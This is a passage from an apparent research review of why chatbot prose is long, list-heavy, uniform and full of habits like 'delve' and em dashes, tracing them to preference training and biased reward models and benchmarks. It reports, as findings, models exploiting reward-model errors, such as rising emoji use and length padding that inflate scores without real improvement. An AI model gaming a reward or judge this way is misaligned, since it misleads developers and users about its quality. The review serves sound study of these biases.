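If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training only raises each one's original probability to a power greater than 1. Suppose the starting model tells four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the power is 2, these become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. If it is 5, they become 79%, 19%, 2% and under 0.1%, so the fourth joke almost disappears even if nobody dislikes it.

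*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer in which two answers to the same prompt had equal correctness scores. It measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both far from zero. When the analysis included all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49.

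These estimates of α can't go straight into the power formula, because the researchers fitted them to the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The odds are easier to use, and with β = 0.1 the idealised calculation turns odds of 1.42 into a factor of about 33. If two answers are equally good but one is one standard deviation more typical, its probability relative to the other would be multiplied by that factor.

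Part of the apparent bias toward typical text may be a reasonable preference for clear prose. Base models also tend to give higher probability to fluent, coherent writing, and the test held only correctness equal. Holding HelpSteer's coherence and verbosity scores equal as well would have shown whether people still preferred typical text.

A further test used five smaller base models and 2,500 preference pairs from each of four datasets. The models gave a higher probability to the winning answer than to the losing one in 51.6% to 61.7% of cases. The lowest figure could be due to chance, but most are well above that range. The effect was no weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, than in the two datasets rated by people. So if this is a typicality bias, replacing human raters with a model would not remove it.

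### Uniformity without a taste for the familiar

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) accepts that typicality bias can remain even in a perfectly estimated reward, and that collecting more preferences would not remove it. But it rejects the wider belief that training always makes models more uniform. In its experiments, models were either less or more varied than the human text they were supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset. Supervised fine-tuning brought their variety closer to that of the human text in both cases. Instruction tuning therefore does not inevitably reduce diversity, and the demonstrations matter as well as the preferences.

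The exponential formula can narrow a model's answers even when raters have no typicality bias. No reward model gives equally good answers exactly the same score. At β = 0.1, an accidental difference of 0.3 in reward multiplies one answer's probability relative to another's by about 20. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that without the KL penalty, training can collapse onto a few answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge such causes and present typicality bias as an additional one, but their experiments don't show how much each contributes.

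Some repetition comes from specific training texts. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's stories about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used after pretraining. It also cites evidence that chat templates, the fixed markup around each turn of a conversation, reduce variety. Developers who reuse model outputs as training data can pass such habits to the next model even if no rater expressed a preference for them.

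Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt rather than the training. In their example, a chat model asked five times for a joke about coffee tells the same one each time, but when asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it tells five different ones. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, this method, called verbalized sampling, made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by an automatic measure. People who compared the outputs also found them more varied. The models had evidently retained this variety through training, even though ordinary requests brought out little of it.

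The gain in diversity may come from asking for several answers at once rather than from asking for probabilities. For jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 with an ordinary request, 58.8 with a request for five jokes, and 62.5 with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. Probabilities accounted for a larger share of the gain in stories and poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, asking a model for all the answers it could give. On simple questions, with up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 93% coverage and the original verbalized sampling prompt reached 78%. These findings concern verbalized sampling as a remedy and don't change the evidence for typicality bias.

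## Why are chatbot answers long and full of headings and lists?

A program can count words, headings and bullet points, so researchers know more about length and layout than about most other habits of model prose. Longer and more structured answers often earn a higher reward, and a chat model in training can add words and bullets more easily than it can improve its content. For a while the main public rankings of chat models also favored longer, more structured answers, so a developer who made answers shorter and plainer risked a lower ranking.

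### Length control began with summaries

OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* used only Reddit posts whose posters had summarised them in 24 to 48 tokens, partly to limit the influence of length. The models trained on raters' choices still learned to write longer summaries than the posters had, though under 48 tokens, because raters preferred longer ones.

OpenAI estimated the effect of length with a logistic regression that predicted raters' choices from who or what wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the predicted result for summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the largest model's win rate against the posters' own summaries fell by about five percentage points, to about 65%. Length accounted for about a third of the model's lead over one of the same size trained only on demonstrations.

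The effect was larger for news articles. Raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average mark of 6.23 out of 7, and the reference summary 5.54. But the three sentences were about 50% longer, and OpenAI estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at equal length, which removes four fifths of the gap. The raters still had good reasons for many of their choices. In the 20 sampled cases where they most strongly favoured the opening sentences, 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 included information that wasn't in the article.

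OpenAI's reward model was more biased towards length than the human raters were. OpenAI asked people to improve existing summaries, and other raters then compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. When the edit made a summary longer, raters preferred it 88.6% of the time and the reward model scored it higher 89.2% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, raters still preferred it 76.2% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time.

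A year later, for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, OpenAI told raters to imagine that each summary had a "budget" equal to its length, and to choose the one that used its budget better. Raters therefore had to consider whether a 200-token summary was good enough to justify being twice as long as a 100-token one. OpenAI found that length had an insignificant effect on quality in this project. The instruction may be the reason, although OpenAI also capped summaries at 128 to 384 tokens, depending on the stage.

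### How much of the reward was for length?

Chat answers have no such cap, and they grew much more. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets and measured how much of the gain in reward came from length. They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the average reward in each group before and after training. Any gain within a group came from something other than length.

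| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average length before and after PPO (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, answers to open questions | Human raters | 100 and 230 | 2% |
| Stack, answers to technical questions | Upvotes on a website | 203 and 257 | 53% |
| RLCD, conversations | Generated automatically | 59 and 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with labels from hired raters, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. This estimate is less reliable because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the share of the gain not due to length rose to only 15%.

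Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated raters (language models standing in for people) preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model.

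The simulated raters do not seem to have judged answers by length alone. When Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The model trained on the length formula won more often with 118 tokens. They suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged padding such as repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive.

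Much of the extra length did not make the simulated raters prefer an answer. Rescaling the rewards during WebGPT training kept answers to an average of 128 tokens, and the simulated raters chose them over the 230-token answers 49% of the time. Penalising length directly worked less well, because training then failed to raise the reward on two of the datasets.

Singhal and colleagues trace long answers mainly to the reward models. Raters chose the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, but among eight answers to the same prompt, length and reward had a correlation of 0.72. The reward models learned little from most of the training pairs. Where they were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when raters had chosen the shorter one.

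The researchers also tried removing pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the length bias, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Apparently it had learned little from those raters' choices besides a preference for length. On Stack, the reward model's accuracy was 61.9% after the same change, and the chat model trained with it wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before PPO. Simulated raters preferred them to the 257-token answers 57% of the time. Developers can therefore train a model to write better answers without making them longer, if the preference data contain enough other information about quality.

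### How few examples can teach a preference for lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a reward model learns to prefer formatted answers. They removed every answer containing bold type or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for that formatting, always marking the formatted one as preferred.

They then tested the reward model on 200 other pairs that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model would choose each version about half the time.

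| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. These pairs probably had such a large effect because the two responses in each differed in only one way, while responses in real preference data usually differ in many ways at once. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive a reward model can be, but not how many raters who prefer lists it takes to produce a bias.

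The preference also carried over to chat models. Llama 3 8B already used a lot of bold type and lists, and DPO increased both, even when the training data for the reward model that labelled the pairs contained neither. In a comparison that started from a less biased model, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO increased the formatting more than one round of DPO on a fixed set of answers. In the first two methods, the model keeps generating new answers and getting them scored, which gives it more chances to find what the reward model scores highly.

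### Rankings that rewarded the same habits

Models could easily raise their scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that developers of open models used widely, by writing longer answers. The benchmark asks a model 805 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Its creators at first did not correct for length because people had shown similar biases. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

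Their correction predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{base}}}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, φ is the weight of length, *L* is the length of an answer, and *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences. The last term accounts for differences in question difficulty. The tanh function flattens for large differences, so an extra paragraph counts for less when an answer is already much longer. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate. The baseline model's win rate then varied less between concise and detailed answers, from 41.9% to 51.6%.

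Models that wrote less did better in the corrected ranking. An older GPT-4 with fairly short answers rose 20 places, while several open models trained on preferences fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the length bias.

Correcting for length also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with LMArena, where the public votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07). LMArena's votes were not corrected for length, so the closer match suggests that the model judge favoured length more than the public did. *From Lists to Emojis* found that GPT-4 and human voters both favoured bold type and lists, GPT-4 usually more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favoured emoji and links. Developers who relied on a model judge were therefore optimising for a judge that favoured formatting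 more strongly than the public did.

LMArena had its own problem. In August 2024, many users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. An ordinary LMArena score is the strength *s* of a model in a Bradley–Terry formula. Style control adds four terms to it:

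$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}$$

Each *f* is the number of tokens, headings, lists or bold passages in one answer. Dividing the difference by the sum makes it relative to the size of the counts, so a gap of 20 tokens matters more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS also put the features on a common scale so that their weights γ could be compared.

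The weight was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one unit longer than an equally strong model's answer wins about 56% of the time. An answer of the same length with one more unit of lists wins less than 51% of the time. Without the length term, the weight for lists rises to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

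These small weights for Markdown seem to conflict with the 19-point advantage that Movva and colleagues found on LMArena after adjusting for length. One possible reason is that the LMSYS formula includes which model wrote each answer. If strong models also use more headings, some of the advantage that Movva and colleagues attributed to Markdown would be counted as model strength in that formula. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with a single correct answer, where layout may matter less.

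Even modest weights changed the ranking, because many models had similar scores. The table shows each model's overall rank under different corrections.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
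| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Correcting for Markdown helped Claude 3 Opus far more than correcting for length, so its plain layout had probably lost it votes. The top model stayed first under every correction. LMSYS names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it rose only one place on difficult prompts.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A dispute over Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed what a developer could gain by tuning a model to LMArena's voters. Meta announced the model with an LMArena score of 1417, enough for second place, and said the score belonged to an experimental chat version. That version wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji, and Meta released a different version for download.

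LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model had been customised to suit human preferences. It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes, and said that style and tone had been important to the results. It also tightened its rules for developers. The released model ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop of about 30 places doesn't show the effect of emoji and length alone.

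The original style control did not account for emoji or enthusiasm. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* observed that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones, and extended the correction to the number of emoji and the answer's sentiment, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

### But aren't longer answers often better?

Long answers and lists are sometimes better for the reader. A complete explanation takes more words than a partial one, and a list of steps is easier to follow while cooking or assembling furniture. Raters who choose such answers aren't making a mistake, and a developer who penalised every extra word would lose detail that people value.

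The evidence that people prefer structure is stronger than the evidence that they prefer length. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs, people usually chose the more structured version, but they did not usually choose the longer one. People seem to like longer answers when the extra length adds information and dislike them when it doesn't.

Raters can also favor length or style over accuracy. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had human raters and language models judge machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *From Lists to Emojis* reports cases where bold type led GPT-4 to prefer the answer with worse content. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that model judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of alignment, so a developer can raise a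 model's ranking without improving it on those measures.

Regression can't separate useful length from padding. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time and its answers are one unit longer on LMArena's scale. Subtracting the length weight of 0.249 from A's lead reduces its predicted win rate to about 54%. That figure is fairer if the extra words are padding, but too low if they are worked steps that make A's answers more useful. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that step-by-step reasoning may make an answer both longer and better.

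Dubois and colleagues say their correction assumes that a benchmark's users want to compare models as if their answers had the same length. A user who wants a short answer may learn more from comparing the answers the models actually give. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on human and AI feedback, uses a similar regression and calls it "imperfect" because it works only if the formula captures how length affects preference. Its preferred solution is to train the models to write answers of similar length.

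An experiment that randomly varied the length and layout of answers while keeping their content fixed would separate these effects better. In 2024 LMSYS said it hoped to run such experiments.

### Correcting length and layout in training

A correction to a ranking doesn't change how a model writes. To do that, developers have to correct the reward. *ODIN* (2024) trains a reward model to separate the quality of an answer from its length. Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting, with two scores for each answer:

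$$r(y) = r_{\text{quality}}(y) + r_{\text{style}}(y)$$

The sum has to predict raters' choices in the usual way. Training also adds a second penalty,

$$\left|\text{corr}(r_{\text{quality}}, n)\right| - \text{corr}(r_{\text{style}}, n)$$

where *n* is the number of list items or bold words and corr is the correlation across a batch of answers. This penalty is smallest when the quality score has no correlation with formatting and the style score follows it closely. The style score thus absorbs the raters' taste for lists, and developers can discard it before they train the chat model.

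In tests on pairs that differed only in formatting, the ordinary reward model preferred lists 92.5% of the time and bold type 89.0%. With the correction, these figures fell to 53.0% and 50.5%, and the reward model scored about the same or better on RewardBench. Deleting every training pair that contained formatting also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data, and the reward model's score on difficult chat questions fell from 71.4 to 64.4.

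In tests with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, *ODIN* balanced quality and length better than adjusting the training settings or penalising length directly. But its quality score isn't allowed to vary with length or formatting, so it can't reward longer or more structured answers even when they are better.

DPO has no separate reward model to split, but developers can correct it in a similar way, and Dubois and colleagues mention a 2024 method by Park and colleagues that does so. A simple version charges the chat model a small amount α for every token. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this charge changes the winner's lead over the loser to

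$$\beta \ln\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l)} + \alpha\,(L_w - L_l)$$

where *w* is the winning answer and *l* the losing one. When the winner is longer, the last term already accounts for part of its win, so training pushes the model less strongly towards it. When a short answer wins, the push is stronger. A correction for length need not affect layout, though. The Tülu 3 model in Lambert's example went through a length-corrected form of DPO and still answered in numbered points and bullets.

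*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent account from a large company. It covers the models behind the AI characters that people can create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. Before training a reward model on these choices, Meta filters the pairs by how much the replies differ in length and number of emoji.

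Meta also tracks a changing list of stylistic features, including length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases such as "I feel like". It compares how often each feature appears in chosen and rejected replies, and in the model outputs it keeps and discards when selecting examples to imitate. It measures the features again after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so it can tell which stage caused a sudden rise in emoji, for example.

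Average replies stayed between about 50 and 65 tokens over 15 versions, and the share containing lists changed little, so preference training does not always make answers steadily longer. But these figures are weak evidence about the length of answers from today's general assistants, because short replies suit a conversation with a fictional character and the last of these versions went live in April 2025.

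Emoji were harder to control. The share of replies containing them more than tripled between the first version and the last, peaking around versions 11 and 12. In 70.7% of comparisons on user prompts, the reward model scored version 12's reply above its predecessor's, but engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%, a sign that training had exploited the reward model's errors. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data, reduced emoji use in later versions, and now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning.

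User feedback can also favour long answers. Users of Meta's chatbot characters rarely gave a thumbs-up to clarifying questions, and saved it for the concrete answer that followed. Models trained to predict a thumbs-up therefore scored wordy replies higher than clarifying questions. This was one of several reasons Meta decided not to use these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

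Correcting the reward model may not be enough either. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emoji could not earn any reward directly. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the earlier messages in each conversation, because language models tend to copy the style of the text they are continuing. The reward model might also have kept rewarding a cheerful tone, which brought emoji with it. Meta now also cleans the conversations it uses as training prompts, removing overused phrases and repairing inconsistent Markdown.

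## Where do "delve", the em dash and the typical sentence patterns come from?

Many readers say they can recognise chatbot prose by small habits, such as the word "delve", the em dash and sentences of the form "it's not X, it's Y". To attribute these habits to raters, researchers would need to show that a habit grew during preference training and that people tend to choose text that has it. Studies of these habits have usually tested only one of the two. Most compare a base model with the same model after instruction tuning, which includes both training on demonstrations and preference training, so the comparison can't show which of these added the habit.

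### Words that appear after instruction tuning

*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2, a small Meta model with 3 billion parameters. The study used 9,853 abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common, taken from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Each version received the first half of every abstract and continued it, producing more than two million words in total.

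The instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of them more often than the scientists had in the real second halves of their abstracts. These words include 28 of the 32 that earlier research had identified as typical of chatbots. From the base model to the instruct model, "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2.

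The size of the increase for a single word is less certain. The lowest rates in the published list are multiples of about 0.6, so the increase of more than 8,000% for "nuanced" probably depends on a single use by the base model. Some words are on the list because of what the abstracts were about. Several were about radar, for example, and the instruct model kept mentioning it while the base model did not.

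### Do raters prefer these words?

Juzek and Ward then tested whether people choose text that contains more of these words. They had the instruct model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts from keywords, and gave each version a score by adding up the scores of its words:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{f_{\text{instruct}}(w) - f_{\text{base}}(w)}{10\, f_{\text{base}}(w)}$$

Here *f* is how often each model used the word *w*. A word that the instruct model used twice as often as the base model scores 0.1, while "nuanced" scores 8.3. The researchers selected 30 pairs in which two versions of the same abstract had very different scores but similar lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7. A version could therefore score high by using "nuanced" once, even if it had few of the other words.

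The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, 90% of them from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. The participants saw the two versions side by side and chose the one they preferred overall. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of them favoured the version with the higher score.

Juzek and Ward report this result as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but used it to test whether 52.4% differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The same figures imply a 95% range of about 49% to 56%, so the participants may have had no preference.

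The researchers excluded 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8%, mostly for missing an instruction, hidden in the text, to click the left button. Such exclusions are normal in online experiments. But the researchers suggest that hurried raters may treat certain words as a sign of quality, and people who read carefully enough to pass the checks may do this less, so the exclusions may have removed the behaviour the researchers wanted to study.

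The result for "nuanced" also fits poorly with the theory that raters' taste explains these words. Participants chose the higher-scoring version 54.5% of the time when it did not contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison and say it needs more data. Still, participants seemed to avoid the word that had increased most. Under the idealised formula for preference training, with β at 0.1, an increase of about 80-fold would require raters to choose text with the word about 61% of the time. If Meta's raters shared these participants' taste, a direct preference for "nuanced" is unlikely to have caused its increase.

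Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible source of the overused words because nothing else in Llama's instruction tuning is known to cause overuse. But their comparison does not rule out demonstrations as the source, and it covers a single small model. The instruct model also wrote both versions in each pair, so they may have differed in sentence structure or other ways that affected people's choices.

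### "Delve" and the African English theory

The 2025 experiment can't explain "delve", because Juzek and Ward removed every version that contained it or any of 20 other well-known chatbot words. They had tested those words a year earlier in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024). They found that the frequency of "delves" in PubMed abstracts rose from 0.21 per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. When they asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, to write abstracts, it used "delves" 183 times per million words.

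They then showed pairs of short abstracts to 201 people in India. One abstract in each pair contained at least three of the 21 words, and the other contained none. Participants showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the version without the listed words about 58% of the time. For the other pairs, they leaned very slightly towards the version with the listed words, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

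We can infer little from this result about the raters who helped train ChatGPT in 2022. By 2024 "delve" was well known as a sign of AI writing, and Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had become wary of it. The test abstracts were also awkward, because GPT-3.5 had to fit the words in whether they belonged or not. In one abstract about spinal injuries, the findings "surpass previous knowledge". Neither experiment shows whether people liked "delve" before it became famous.

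According to a popular theory, "delve" is more common in the English that some African raters speak, such as Nigerian English, and ChatGPT picked it up from their work. Juzek and Ward attribute this theory to Alex Hern's April 2024 technology column in *The Guardian*, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. Kenya often comes up in the same discussion because of a 2023 report in *Time* about Kenyan workers whom OpenAI used to make ChatGPT less toxic. Those workers labelled toxic text, which is a different job from choosing the better of two answers, so the report is weak evidence about the source of ChatGPT's vocabulary.

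Juzek and Ward checked the theory against the International Corpus of English, which collects samples of English from different countries. They found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any national variety. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because most of the samples contain about a million words. In news text and on Wikipedia, "delve" appears only once or twice per million words. A country where people used it twice as often would be hard to identify from a sample of that size.

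A difference in dialect would also explain only part of the habit. GPT-3.5 used "delves" about 570 times as often as PubMed abstracts had on average, so even if Nigerian writers used it ten times as often as other people, training would still have had to amplify their usage many times over. The overused words also differ between models. In the same test, GPT-4o mini used "delves" only 23 times per million but "underscores" 1,049 times per million, up from 60 for GPT-3.5. A stable dialect among raters wouldn't predict that change, although OpenAI may have changed its raters or reduced "delve" deliberately.

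Information about the raters doesn't settle the question either, although OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT contractors found only one African. Most participants in the 2025 experiment were African, but there was no comparison group from elsewhere, so the result can't show whether African readers like these words more than other readers. Juzek and Ward suggest that age may also matter. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots existed.

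### The em dash

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces the em dash to Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type. Much of the text used in pretraining comes from websites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where people write in Markdown. Markdown marks list items and section breaks with dashes, though not with em dashes. Freeburg suggests that models learn to separate ideas with dashes and that later training strengthens or weakens the habit. When a user asks for plain prose, the model drops the headings and lists but can keep the em dash, because it is ordinary punctuation.

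To test this, Freeburg asked 12 instruct models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics. Each model also wrote essays with an added instruction to use only flowing prose, without Markdown. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words for some of the models.

| Model | Ordinary request | Prose without Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
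| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed nearly all Markdown from every model's essays, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 kept most of their em dashes. Freeburg sees this as support for the theory, but the same result would be expected if the em dash had nothing to do with Markdown, since the instruction didn't mention dashes. The large drops in em dashes for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are better evidence of a connection, though asking for flowing prose may itself lead a model to use fewer dashes.

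Freeburg also told four of the models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then used none, while GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words. This shows that GPT-4.1 has a strong tendency to use em dashes, but it doesn't explain where that tendency came from.

In eight published essays by people, em dashes averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Even GPT-4.1's rate was within that range, so frequent em dashes alone are poor evidence that a machine wrote a text.

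Freeburg could compare the instruct version of the smallest Llama model in the study with its base model, and instruction tuning had reduced both em dashes and Markdown. The base model used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the instruct model used none in 9,241. Headings, lists and other Markdown features fell from 28 to 5.

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, has suggested digitised nineteenth-century books as another source in pretraining, since writers then used more em dashes. Freeburg thinks books and Markdown may both have contributed. But if pretraining alone had caused the overuse, a base model should already show it, and the Llama base model used only about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words, far fewer than the average in the human essays. Other companies' base models may have used more, since their training data differ, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base models needed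 to check this.

Raters could be responsible for the rest. Freeburg supposes that they like em dashes because these make prose seem precise and educated, but the study collected no ratings and analysed no training data. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to disprove, because it can explain both a high rate of dashes (later training strengthened the habit) and a low one (later training suppressed it).

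OpenAI's position is also unclear. Freeburg cites a post by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as evidence that OpenAI tuned the frequency of em dashes, but describes this in one place as an adjustment in response to users' preferences and in another as a deliberate increase. Only an increase would help explain the overuse. The much lower rate in GPT-5.4 suggests that something in OpenAI's training changed, whether or not em dashes were the target.

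### Grammar before and after instruction tuning

Chatbot prose also differs from human prose in ways that readers may not notice. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared the grammar of texts by people and by six language models. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), each model received about 500 words of human writing and wrote the next 500. The researchers measured 66 features, such as how often a text uses the passive voice.

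Instruct models used present participial clauses ("The storm passed, *leaving the streets flooded*") two to five times as often as people did. They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "reduction" in "the reduction of costs". The result is a dense style with many nouns. It still differs from academic English, which often uses passives without a named agent. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used these passives about half as often as people did.

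The Llama base models were closer to the human rates. The published version, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2025), reports that instruct models differ from human writing more than base models do, and that the differences remain in larger models. Instruction tuning therefore seems to be a main source of the dense style, but the comparison doesn't show whether raters preferred that style.

This style can also affect what people write with a model's help. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with language models had about 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when the models were supposed to make only minimal edits, they removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. Losing phrases such as "I found" makes an essay less personal.

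Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, tested how well models could continue texts in many genres. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text and compared its continuation with what the human author had written next. Their comparison used six dimensions of style that the linguist Douglas Biber developed from features that tend to occur together. One runs from involved, conversational writing to dense, informational writing. For each dimension *d*, their measure is

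$$b_d = \frac{\text{average difference between the human and model continuations}}{\text{standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts}}$$

The denominator matters because a human author's style also changes during a text, and some dimensions change more than others.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human style in English. Overall, it differed from the human continuations about as much as the two parts of the human texts differed from each other. OpenAI's davinci-002, an older base model, also did well. Most models made their texts more informational and more explicit about who or what they were referring to. In one example from a memoir, the Llama base model stayed close to the author's style, while GPT-4.5 added many descriptive adjectives.

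Some of the gap between base and instruct models may come from the prompts. In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), Milička, Marklová and Cvrček describe how they collected the texts. They gave the base models only the text to continue. The instruct models tended to summarise or analyse it instead, so the researchers also told them to continue in the same style for at least 5,000 words. Asking for such a long text could have changed how the instruct models wrote.

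Milička and colleagues also found that a prompt can shift a model's style considerably. When they gave GPT-3.5 a leaked copy of ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions OpenAI placed before each conversation, the model's English became closer in style to GPT-4's than to its own writing with a short prompt. It also became one of the least human-like in the comparison. A habit that people notice in ChatGPT may therefore come partly from OpenAI's instructions rather than from raters' choices.

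Users still may not be able to prompt the habits away easily. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that prompts reduced some differences from human style only marginally. The two findings are compatible, since a prompt may change a model's style without making it more like human writing.

### Which stage of training adds the habit?

Comparing a model before and after each stage of instruction tuning gives better evidence of where a habit comes from than comparing only the base and finished versions. If the habit appears after the model learns from demonstrations but before preference training begins, that model's preference data can't have introduced it.

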